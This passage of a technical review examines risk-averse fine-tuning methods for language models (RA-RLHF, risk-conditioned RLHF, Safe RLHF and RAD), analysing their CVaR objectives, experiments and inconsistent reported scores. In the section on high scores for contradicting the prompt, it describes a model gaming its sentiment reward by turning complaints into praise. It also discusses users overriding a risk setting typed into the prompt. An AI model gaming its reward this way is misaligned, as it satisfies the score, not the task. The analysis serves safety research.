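| RLHF | −1.161 ± 0.366 | 44.32 ± 0.36 | 1.693 ± 0.027 | 2.561 ± 0.077 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.514 | 47.39 ± 0.93 | 2.057 ± 0.058 | 2.834 ± 0.053 |

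RA-RLHF has the best score on every task. The comparison with RLHF is the most informative because both methods start from the same model and use the same prompts and reward model. Chaudhary and colleagues used existing checkpoints for Quark and for part of DExperts. The Quark models are more than six times as large as the GPT-2 in these tests, and their developers had not trained them against these particular scores.

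RA-RLHF's largest gain over RLHF is on IMDB, at 0.72 points, but this result is also the least certain. The runs vary so much that the gap's standard error is about 0.36, and with only three runs of each method, the gap could be due to chance. The toxicity results are much more certain. The gap is 0.36 points on Jigsaw, about ten standard errors, and 0.27 points on RealToxicityPrompts, about five. Together, the three tasks are good evidence that RA-RLHF raises this particular score on these prompts.

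### Hard prompts and rare failures

Chaudhary and colleagues compute these "tail" results by running the classifier on the prompts alone, picking the prompts that score badly and averaging the scores of all the responses to them. This average is not an estimate of CVaR. On IMDB, a prompt belongs to the tail if it scores −2.5 or lower.

An average over hard prompts can rise while the worst responses get worse. For example, if one model scores −1.2 on every hard prompt and another scores +0.5 on 80% of them and −3 on the rest, the second has the better average (−0.2), but its worst fifth averages −3 instead of −1.2. Nothing suggests that RA-RLHF made the worst responses worse, and the paper's histograms of output scores show the whole distribution moving upwards. But none of its tables reports the average score of the lowest-scoring responses, which CVaR training is supposed to improve.

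The cutoff for the toxicity tasks is also puzzling. The main text gives +5 for both, but the Jigsaw prompts score from roughly −6 to 8, so that cutoff would include much of the range. The appendix plots a "tail" of Jigsaw prompts between −7 and −5. The paper's two example tail prompts score −3.60 and −2.57, which would fit the main text's definition but not the appendix's.

In the abstract of *Risk Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues say they aim to avoid harmful outputs, "particularly rare but significant events". Their slides for the paper instead describe worst-case prompts that are rare but high-stakes. The slides' description fits the experiments better, although these prompts are not very rare. More than 7% of the IMDB test prompts score below −2.8, and still more score below the cutoff of −2.5.

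The risk levels also don't single out rare events. The algorithm keeps 52 of 128 responses at the end of IMDB training (α = 0.4) and 26 at the end of Jigsaw training (α = 0.2). Even if it kept every instance of a failure that occurs in one response out of a thousand, these failures would make up only one in 400 of the kept responses at α = 0.4 and one in 200 at α = 0.2. Over the whole IMDB run, they would make up about 0.14% of the kept responses, compared with 0.1% for ordinary RLHF. Such a small increase would hardly change how the model treats these failures.

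A smaller α would concentrate training on fewer responses, but with batches of 128, α = 0.01 leaves only two per update. The lowest level that Chaudhary and colleagues tried was 0.2. Their experiments are therefore evidence about improving a model's behavior on a substantial minority of difficult prompts. They did not test whether RA-RLHF can remove a failure that happens once in a thousand or ten thousand responses.

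A useful extra baseline would have been ordinary RLHF that samples hard prompts more often. If it matched RA-RLHF, the benefit would come from the mix of prompts, and developers could get it without discarding any responses. Generating a hundred responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest few scores would show whether RA-RLHF also improves the worst responses that random sampling produces for a given prompt.

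### High scores for contradicting the prompt

The paper prints a few responses to hard prompts that explain some of the improvement on IMDB. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then ends with "The acting". RA-RLHF continues with "was fantastic and I loved", adds that the writer would watch the film over and over, and scores +0.69. The RLHF continuation wanders before concluding that it is "still a good movie", and scores −1.50. Another prompt calls a television film horrendous, cheap and boring. The RA-RLHF continuation praises it as a good comedy with brilliant work and good acting, and scores +0.29, compared with −2.84 for RLHF.

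These continuations are nonsense as reviews, but they are correct answers to the task because the reward model measures only sentiment, and the model has learned to make it positive. RLHF creates the same incentive, but RA-RLHF strengthens it by keeping mostly the low-scoring continuations. Many of those presumably start from bad reviews, so much of the later training consists of turning complaints into praise.

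The Jigsaw examples are more encouraging. One prompt opens a comment under the heading "Crap Article". The RLHF continuation calls the article rubbish and scores −2.49, while the RA-RLHF continuation objects to a detail about the article's title and scores +1.36. The RA-RLHF sentence is clumsy, but it is critical without being abusive, which is closer to what a developer would want. Another prompt calls something "stupid, unthinking". The RLHF continuation adds more insults, while the RA-RLHF continuation adds the word "decision" and demands that someone be accountable and fix it. A continuation can avoid toxicity without changing the writer's opinion, so the toxicity classifier rewards contradicting that opinion less than the sentiment classifier does.

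Perplexity would not detect contradictory reviews, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not whether the model's own responses make sense. A perplexity of 44 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely words. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate it on a fixed set of positive prompts with their original positive continuations. The set contains no angry reviews and none of the model's own output, so a model that turned every complaint into praise could still do well. The rise from 44.32 to 47.39 shows only that RA-RLHF predicts ordinary positive reviews slightly less well than RLHF does.

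The other checks rule out some cruder ways of gaming the score. RA-RLHF's responses have about the same share of distinct words and phrases as RLHF's, and are about as long or longer. Chaudhary and colleagues worried that the model might repeat "great" until it outweighed a negative prompt, but this did not happen.

In every task, the same classifier provides both the training reward and the test score. Chaudhary and colleagues used no second classifier or human raters. RA-RLHF gets higher scores from this classifier on hard prompts, but the printed examples suggest that on IMDB a high score is only loosely related to a good continuation.

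### Average scores and distance from the reference policy

In the two experiments for which the appendix gives averages over all prompts for both methods, RA-RLHF raised the average even though it ignores the best responses. These experiments were the RealToxicityPrompts task with GPT-2 and the IMDB task with GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. Each average comes from a single seed.

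| Experiment | Model | All prompts | Hard prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GPT-J | Untrained GPT-J | −0.06 | −2.67 | 21.58 |
| | RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.13 |
| | RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.03 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 | 3.58 | 1.62 | 174.11 |
| | RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.26 |
| | RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.23 |

RA-RLHF scores about 0.4 points higher than RLHF on hard prompts in both experiments, and 0.23 and 0.29 points higher on all prompts. A larger gain on hard prompts is what one would hope for from risk-averse training. The higher average across all prompts is more surprising, because RLHF trains directly on the average. It suggests that RLHF had not reached the best average it could.

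The GPT-J run shows that the method works on a model fifty times as large, but the experiment was makeshift. Because memory was limited, Chaudhary and colleagues cut the batch size to 8 and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy, so the KL penalty pulled the larger model towards a much weaker one. A 24-hour server limit also stopped training after 70% of the data. If the risk schedule was set for a full pass through the data, training ended before reaching the target risk level.

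RA-RLHF may also score higher because it moved further from the reference policy. In RLHF, a model can usually get a higher reward with a larger KL divergence from that policy, so two methods are easiest to compare when their divergence is equal. The appendix plots the divergence of both models during training, but no table gives the final values, and the main comparison does not match the models on divergence.

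The shared KL target of 6 doesn't ensure that the two methods reach the same divergence, because the controller that adjusts β is slow. At the rate used in these experiments, it can change β by at most about 0.26% per iteration. Over the 194 iterations on IMDB, β could rise from 0.2 to no more than 0.33, however large the divergence. The controller also uses the divergence measured on all responses in RLHF, but only on the kept ones in RA-RLHF.

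A small test of the settings is consistent with a greater distance. Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 on IMDB with several risk levels, keeping i₀ at 30 and ρ at 0.95, and measured the average reward on 5,000 test samples:

| Risk level α | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.34 |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.61 |

Reward and perplexity both rise as α falls, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe as a trade-off. They attribute RA-RLHF's higher perplexity to "more aggressive adjustments" in pursuit of the goal. Ordinary RLHF with a smaller β would also adjust more aggressively and might gain some of the same reward. Training both methods at several values of β and plotting their scores on hard prompts against KL divergence would show how much of RA-RLHF's advantage comes from selecting bad responses.

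## Risk-conditioned RLHF: one model with an adjustable risk level

RA-RLHF fixes the risk level α before training starts. A company that wanted a very cautious medical assistant and a less cautious writing assistant would have to train and store two models. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an input, so its operator can change the risk level without retraining. They call this risk-conditioned RLHF, and it applies to language models an idea that researchers had already used in robots.

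The policy is now π(y | x, α), a distribution over responses that depends on both the prompt and the risk level. The objective is

maximise over π: the average over α and x of CVaR(α) of G(x, Y), with Y drawn from π(· | x, α)

where G is the regularised reward, including the KL penalty. This objective uses the per-prompt tail, whereas RA-RLHF selects responses across prompts, and the difference affects the comparison between the two methods.

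### A learned threshold

The variational form of CVaR needs a trial threshold η. The right η depends on the prompt, because each prompt has its own distribution of rewards, and on α, which determines where that distribution is cut. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to predict η from both. The network averages the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors that represent them inside the language model), adds α to the resulting vector and passes it through one hidden layer of 256 units.

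One training round in their main experiments works as follows:

1. Draw 8 prompts, and for each prompt draw a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt, with the policy set to that prompt's risk level.
3. Predict η for each prompt and compute G for each response.
4. Move each prompt's η in proportion to 1 − (share of responses with G ≤ η)/α.
5. Update the policy with PPO, giving each response the weight η − (η − G)₊/α, minus a further β/α if G ≤ η.

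The threshold rises if too few responses fall below it and drops if too many do. The table shows this for the ten rewards used earlier (−8, −3, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5), treated as values of G for one prompt, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.05. The weights exclude the constant η that every response receives, because it cancels out on average.

| Predicted η | Share at or below η | Change in η | Weight of −8 | Weight of −3 | Weight of 0 |
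|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.1 | up (0.5) | −15.25 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.2 | none | −25.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | down (−0.5) | −40.25 | −15.25 | −0.25 |

In the middle row, the prediction equals the true VaR. Dividing the −25.25 by the ten responses gives about −2.5, the same multiplier as in the sampled CVaR gradient, apart from the small β term. A prediction of −5 is too low, so the variational form gives −6.5, and the policy trains on this underestimate of CVaR until the network's prediction improves. A prediction of 0 gives the true CVaR of −5.5, as does any threshold from −3 to 0 for these rewards.

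A learned threshold can draw on earlier rounds and similar prompts. This helps at α = 0.1, where only about three of 32 responses come from the tail. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient estimates are correct on average for the current η, and that training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective but which may not be the best policy. Their bound on the error of the threshold's gradient grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest value used in training, so the bound is a hundred times as large for 0.01 as for 0.1.

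The sampling settings also limit which failures can appear in training. At each step, the policy sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, so a bad response that starts with a less likely token would never be sampled. This may not matter if the deployed model uses the same cutoff, but it would if someone later removed the cutoff.

### Three ways to supply α

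The simplest way to give the model α is to write it into the prompt. The prefix in this version starts with "Risk control alpha: 0.2" and adds that the model should minimise the average cost of the worst 20% of possible responses.

The other two versions change the model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices. Liu and colleagues train five such corrections for each matrix they adapt, and a small gating network turns α into five mixture weights that sum to 1:

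adjusted matrix = W + (λ/r) · Σ mₖ(α) · BₖAₖ

Here BₖAₖ is the k-th correction, mₖ(α) is its weight, r = 8 is the rank of each correction and λ = 16 is a scaling factor. One version adjusts only the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The other adjusts the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, so α can affect the computation much earlier.

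The attention and final-layer versions both controlled risk better than the prompt version, and the attention version was slightly better than the final-layer one. Liu and colleagues used the attention version for their remaining tests. In a 70-million-parameter model, it added about 0.74 million parameters and made each training update take 8% longer. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it added 19.68 million parameters and made each update take 25% longer.

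### Risk levels between the trained ones

The training grid contains only five values of α, so a setting of 0.4 depends on interpolation. Liu and colleagues prove a bound for this case. If the policy is within ε of the best achievable CVaR at every trained level, then at any level in between its shortfall is at most

ε + 2Lh

where h is the largest gap between neighbouring trained levels and L limits how quickly CVaR can change with α. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the policy's probabilities change smoothly with α.

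The bound is too loose to be useful for the paper's experiments. L is at least the full range of possible rewards divided by the smallest trained α. With h = 0.2 and a smallest α of 0.1, the term 2Lh is at least four times the reward range, but no policy can fall short by more than the range itself. Reducing the term to a tenth of the range would require h to be at most 0.005, which means training at least 161 levels between 0.1 and 0.9. Training also doesn't guarantee a small ε.

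The evidence for interpolation therefore comes from experiments. On a task that measures harmful answers, Liu and colleagues retrained the model with only three levels, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Its scores at the untrained levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 fell by at most 0.05, with standard deviations of about 0.2. When they instead used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, leaving out the upper part of the range, the score at 0.8 fell from 9.19 to 9.01. The model seems to interpolate much better than the theorem can guarantee.

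### The experiments

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters. The appendix repeats some of them with Pythia-2.8B and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. There were three tasks:

- On IMDB, the model continues film reviews, and the score is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, the model continues web text, and the score is minus the probability that a classifier assigns to toxicity.
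- On Safe-RLHF, a task built on a dataset that covers 19 categories of harm, the score is minus the harm estimated by a cost model.

For each test prompt, Liu and colleagues generated 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α. They then averaged these results across prompts. This directly measures the quality of the worst responses to each prompt, which Chaudhary and colleagues had not done.

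As baselines, they trained RA-RLHF separately at five fixed risk levels, and they tested every policy at four other levels. Higher scores in the table are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Task | Policy | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.4 | CVaR at 0.6 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Untrained | 0.52 ± 0.09 | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.16 |
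| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 0.66 ± 0.26 | 0.71 ± 0.26 | 0.75 ± 0.25 | 0.79 ± 0.25 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.3 | 0.58 ± 0.26 | 0.73 ± 0.22 | 0.79 ± 0.24 | 0.83 ± 0.26 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.5 | 0.45 ± 0.28 | 0.66 ± 0.23 | 0.79 ± 0.23 | 0.84 ± 0.27 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.25 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.76 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.24 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 0.29 ± 0.25 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.69 ± 0.24 | 0.89 ± 0.26 |
| | Risk-conditioned | 0.67 ± 0.19 | 0.73 ± 0.20 | 0.79 ± 0.22 | 0.90 ± 0.20 |
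| Safe-RLHF | Untrained | −2.83 ± 0.09 | −2.66 ± 0.10 | −2.60 ± 0.08 | −2.38 ± 0.16 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 ± 0.23 | 8.68 ± 0.20 | 9.06 ± 0.21 | 9.14 ± 0.20 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.3 | 7.01 ± 0.23 | 8.72 ± 0.22 | 8.90 ± 0.21 | 9.12 ± 0.23 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.5 | 5.75 ± 0.20 | 7.49 ± 0.21 | 8.87 ± 0.17 | 9.10 ± 0.21 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.7 | 5.47 ± 0.23 | 6.85 ± 0.24 | 8.78 ± 0.22 | 9.16 ± 0.23 |
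| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 ± 0.22 | 6.62 ± 0.22 | 7.55 ± 0.23 | 8.74 ± 0.22 |
| | Risk-conditioned | 8.54 ± 0.16 | 8.71 ± 0.18 | 9.08 ± 0.20 | 9.19 ± 0.22 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Untrained | −0.460 ± 0.091 | −0.440 ± 0.104 | −0.420 ± 0.083 | −0.400 ± 0.158 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | −0.105 ± 0.036 | −0.098 ± 0.018 | −0.092 ± 0.046 | −0.086 ± 0.021 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.3 | −0.126 ± 0.028 | −0.097 ± 0.032 | −0.093 ± 0.044 | −0.082 ± 0.039 |
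| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.5 | −0.174 ± 0.054 | −0.112 ± 0.032 | −0.091 ± 0.034 | −0.083 ± 0.044 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.7 | −0.238 ± 0.055 | −0.151 ± 0.047 | −0.106 ± 0.041 | −0.084 ± 0.027 |
| | RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | −0.292 ± 0.063 | −0.191 ± 0.054 | −0.121 ± 0.046 | −0.094 ± 0.037 |
| | Risk-conditioned | −0.105 ± 0.039 | −0.096 ± 0.038 | −0.090 ± 0.037 | −0.083 ± 0.029 |

On IMDB, training RA-RLHF more cautiously, at a risk level of 0.1 instead of 0.9, raises CVaR at 0.2 from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowers CVaR at 0.8 from 0.89 to 0.79. With standard deviations near 0.25 and five seeds, the gain is about 2.3 standard errors, while the loss is only about 0.6 and could easily be chance.

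On Safe-RLHF, the policy trained at risk level 0.1 scores higher than the one trained at 0.9, both when tested at 0.2 (8.48 against 5.57) and at 0.8 (9.14 against 8.74). The result at 0.8 is odd because the policy trained at 0.9 should do well there, yet it has the lowest score of the five. On RealToxicityPrompts, the more cautious policy, trained at 0.1, is much better at 0.2 (−0.105 against −0.292), and the two are about equal at 0.8 (−0.086 against −0.094).

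### Problems with the scores

Many of these figures are inconsistent with each other. With 64 responses per prompt, the four columns give the average scores of the lowest-scoring 13, 26, 39 and 52 responses, which determine the average of each successive group of 13. For the IMDB policy trained at 0.9, the lowest 39 responses average 0.69 and the lowest 52 average 0.89. The highest-scoring 13 of those 52 would have to average 1.49, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1.

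The scores for the Safe-RLHF policy trained at 0.3 are inconsistent in a different way. They imply that the second group of 13 responses averages 10.43 and the third 9.26, but the third should average higher because the responses are ordered from worst to best. Most of the fifteen RA-RLHF rows fail one of these two checks by more than rounding can explain. Liu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies, and drawing fresh responses for each column should cause only small ones.

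This undermines the apparent trade-off on IMDB in particular. If the 0.69 is right, that policy's CVaR at 0.8 can be at most 0.77, below the cautious policy's 0.79, so there is no trade-off. The trade-off may be real if the 0.69 is too low.

The results for the larger models are inconclusive. The next table gives the appendix results for the two extreme RA-RLHF policies and the risk-conditioned model. Each cell lists CVaR at 0.2, then CVaR at 0.8.

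| Model and task | RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | Risk-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, IMDB | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.90 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Safe-RLHF | 8.53, 9.19 | 5.62, 8.79 | 8.61, 9.38 |
| Pythia-2.8B, RealToxicityPrompts | −0.100, −0.081 | −0.287, −0.089 | −0.102, −0.075 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safe-RLHF | 8.59, 9.25 | 5.68, 8.86 | 8.68, 9.44 |

On each dataset, every fixed-risk score for Pythia-2.8B is higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M score by the same amount, which is 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on RealToxicityPrompts. The two untrained models differ by the same amounts. Llama's fixed-risk scores are all 0.11 or 0.12 above Pythia-70M's. Separately trained models would not normally differ by such constant amounts, since the Safe-RLHF scores vary by about 0.2 between seeds of the same model. The paper doesn't comment on the pattern, and until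 someone explains it, the appendix is weak independent confirmation.

### What the adjustable level adds

Taken at face value, the results show that one risk-conditioned model can nearly match several models trained for individual risk levels. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a separate RA-RLHF policy at each of the four test levels. On Pythia-70M, the risk-conditioned model, which had never trained at those levels, came within 0.04 points of these policies on Safe-RLHF, 0.03 on IMDB and 0.004 on RealToxicityPrompts.

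But a developer could use the RA-RLHF policy trained at a risk level of 0.1 for everything. That policy is within 0.06 points of the risk-conditioned model at every test level on Safe-RLHF, and within 0.003 on RealToxicityPrompts. The risk-conditioned model has a sizeable advantage only on IMDB, where it scores 0.90 against 0.79 at a risk level of 0.8, and that difference depends on noisy scores. An adjustable level is worth having only if less caution brings some benefit, and it brought almost none on two of the three tasks.

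One ablation varies the number of LoRA corrections, and the version with a single correction serves as a control. The mixture weights sum to 1, so its only weight is always 1 and α has no effect on the model. On Safe-RLHF, this version scored 7.34 at α = 0.2, compared with 8.54 for the version with five corrections, and 8.68 compared with 9.19 at α = 0.8. Its average score was 7.6% lower. Being able to respond to α therefore seems to help when training mixes several risk levels, although the extra parameters may account for some of the gain. Going from five corrections to sixteen improved the average by only 0.4%.

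Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether α controls the tail, by varying the model's α and measuring the worst fifth of its responses each time. A higher α made these responses worse. Their score fell from 8.55 at α = 0.16 to 6.12 at α = 0.46 on Safe-RLHF, and from 0.66 to 0.50 on IMDB. Liu and colleagues report no matching test of what improves in return, such as the average score or helpfulness.

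The printed examples from Pythia-2.8B don't show much benefit either. When a user asks how to make a poison to kill their boss, the response begins with a refusal at all four risk levels. At risk level 0.2, it scores 4.53 and advises talking to the boss. At 0.8, it scores −2.29 and then suggests that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt, which makes it less safe but no more useful.

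An alternative to training on α is to blend two fixed-risk models during generation by averaging their scores for each next token. This did worse, scoring 7.20 on Safe-RLHF at 0.2. Liu and colleagues explain that blending can't produce an intermediate answer that has a low probability under both models. For example, if one model refuses 98% of the time, the other complies 98% of the time, and each gives a careful partial answer 1% of the time, an equal blend gives the partial answer only about 5% of the time.

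### Is the new algorithm better than RA-RLHF?

Liu and colleagues also ran their algorithm at one fixed risk level at a time, and it usually beat RA-RLHF trained at the same level. They suggest that selecting the lowest-scoring responses is less effective than following the gradient of the variational form. This explanation is plausible because RA-RLHF's simplified selection departs from the true CVaR gradient.

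The type of tail could also explain the difference. The evaluation measures the per-prompt tail, which the new algorithm optimises. The RA-RLHF baseline used the official code with its default settings, so it presumably still selected the worst responses across prompts. The amounts of data may differ too. The new algorithm's 10,000 rounds produce 2.56 million responses. If RA-RLHF's defaults included the original number of iterations, it trained on about 25,000 IMDB responses, roughly a hundredth as many. Running RA-RLHF with 32 responses per prompt and selecting the worst for each prompt would separate these explanations.

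As a check on the scoring models, Google's Gemma 4 31B independently rated the safety of Pythia-70M's responses from 0 to 10. On Safe-RLHF, the best of the five fixed-risk policies won between 41.5% and 47.3% of comparisons with the risk-conditioned model, while the RA-RLHF policies trained at the exact test levels won between 52.5% and 56.4%. On the other two tasks, both baselines won about half. These results make it less likely that the risk-conditioned model merely exploits the original cost model. But Gemma rated only safety, so its ratings don't show whether a less cautious setting is more helpful.

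### Choosing α and deciding who controls it

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure for choosing α. In other fields, they write, people usually follow regulations or compare the results of several values. Energy planners often use values from 0.1 down to 0.01. Most of that range is below any α the model trained on, and at 0.01 a sample of 32 responses would usually contain none from the tail. Setting α to 0.01 would therefore not be enough for an operator of a medical chatbot who wanted to guard against one-in-a-hundred failures, because the model would first need new training with far more responses per prompt.

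Liu and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose a large α to make the model less cautious. For high-stakes uses such as medical or legal advice, they recommend limiting users to a range of α values the developer has validated, logging their choices, and adding separate safety filters and human oversight.

A stricter arrangement keeps the setting away from ordinary users. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train models to follow written safety rules, such as a game studio's policy on violent scenes. Only authorised people, such as the studio's safety experts, may propose rules, and the provider reviews them before use. Everyone else gets a version with the approved rules already in place. The same process would work for α, although α is a much less precise control. The studio's rules can permit fight scenes and still forbid hate speech,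 whereas a larger α makes the model less cautious about everything the cost model measures.

A provider could also let users ask for more caution but not less. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes a model that checks a built-in global policy before any policy the user has defined. The provider could similarly set a maximum α, and the model would use the smaller of that maximum and the user's choice.

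The provider might also adjust the setting during a conversation. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) proposes this for a different control, a small add-on whose strength a provider could raise when it flags a session as suspicious. Tests at each strength showed a gradual trade-off between resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests. Similar tests for α would show an operator how much a cautious setting reduces compliance with ordinary users' harmless requests.

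Users can tamper with α more easily if it is a line of text in the prompt, because they can type a conflicting line that the model might follow. If α goes through the gating network instead, nothing in the conversation can change it. But if the developer publishes the whole model, anyone who runs it can choose α. To prevent this, the developer could fix α, add the resulting mixture of corrections to the original weights, and publish only the combined weights, which no longer have an adjustable risk level.

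## Safe RLHF and RAD: from limiting average harm to limiting the whole distribution

RA-RLHF and risk-conditioned RLHF both give each response a single score. If the score measures only harm, a model can score well by refusing every request. If it combines harm and helpfulness, a dangerous answer can still score well if it is useful enough. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores the two separately, and maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping average harm below a limit. RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which Chittepu and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the separate scores but constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of the average.

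### A cost model with a zero point

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers first label each response as safe or harmful. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. The workers then compared responses to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Detailed instructions for a would-be serial killer could therefore rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

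The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings, through the Bradley–Terry formula, and also from the labels, through

P(response is harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(x, y)))

A cost of 0 is therefore the boundary between safe and harmful. A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that a worker would call the response harmful, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance. The labels also give all prompts the same zero point, so arbitrary offsets between prompts are less of a problem when their costs are pooled to find the tail.

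The cost model makes many mistakes. The version that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified about 86% of test responses and ranked about 70% of pairs. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that such a model reacts to alarming words, so it can label a harmless answer unsafe for mentioning picking a lock.

### A price on harm

Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. They found this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

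maximise over π: E[r(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Training also used the usual KL penalty. The limit τ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the two later rounds.

To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm. The policy trains on r − λc, and λ changes after each update according to

new ln λ = ln λ + rate × λ × (average cost − τ)

Suppose λ is 1, the rate is 0.04 and the limit τ is −3, as in the third round. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ drops to 0.92. The penalty for harm therefore grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below.

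Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for a fixed λ:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( [r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)] / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, which were Dai and colleagues' initial settings in two of their three rounds, one extra point of cost makes a response about 22,000 times less likely. Real training stops far short of this optimum. But the formula shows that a limit on the average can push strongly against rare failures while λ is well above zero.

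The limit on average cost doesn't prevent rare terrible responses when the average is already low enough. The policy from the earlier example meets a limit of 0 even though 1% of its responses are terrible, so λ shrinks towards zero and training penalizes those responses less and less. Even when λ is high, each additional point of cost adds the same penalty, so going from −11 to −10 counts as much as going from 49 to 50.

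### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They ran three rounds of training, each with fresh labels, a new reward model and a new cost model. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data.

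Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The test prompts covered the 14 harm categories and included some of the provocations, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Along with the constraint, new prompts and cost models probably contributed to the improvement.

The final model was also more helpful. Dai and colleagues used comparisons between models to compute Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Based on human ratings, the final model scored 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Based on GPT-4's ratings, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

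To test whether λ needed to change during training, Dai and colleagues also trained models on r − νc with seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. In theory, fixing the weight at the final value of λ gives the same optimum as the constrained problem. An adjustable λ therefore helps by finding a suitable weight automatically, and perhaps also by aiding training along the way.

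In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also object to an average limit and add that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. Their method reapplies a risk measure at every token, which they describe as more conservative than applying it once to the total. The high-confidence and certifiable versions of Safe RLHF still limit an average cost.

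### First-order stochastic dominance

RAD compares the costs of the new policy with those of the reference policy at every quantile. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses do not exceed, so that Q(0.5) is the median cost and the worst tenth starts at Q(0.9). The new policy is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

In other words, the new policy exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference policy does. A policy that meets this demanding standard has an equal or lower mean cost and an equal or lower CVaR at every risk level, so nobody has to choose α.

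Stochastic dominance is often too demanding to rank two policies. If one has a better median and the other a better tail, neither dominates. *Beyond Expectations: Learning with Stochastic Dominance Made Practical* gives this as one reason machine learning has rarely used dominance, along with the difficulty of checking a condition at infinitely many quantiles. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, had already found a workable version for rewards. They trained models so that the rewards of good responses would dominate those of bad ones, and penalised violations instead of forbidding them.

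RAD adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a minimum κ:

gap = ∫₀¹ w(q) · [Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)]₊ dq ≥ κ

The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero, and w(q) is the weight of each quantile. Suppose the reference policy has three equally likely costs, −2, 3 and 6, and the new policy has −4, 1 and 9. From best to worst, the reference costs minus the new costs are 2, 2 and −3. With equal weights, the gap is (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33. The reverse gap, which counts only the quantiles where the new policy is worse, is 3/3 = 1. The mean cost falls from 2.33 to 2, and this drop of 0.33 equals the gap minus the reverse gap.

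The same relation holds for any weights that add up to 1. If ρ is the weighted average of the cost quantiles, then

ρ(reference) − ρ(new) = gap − reverse gap

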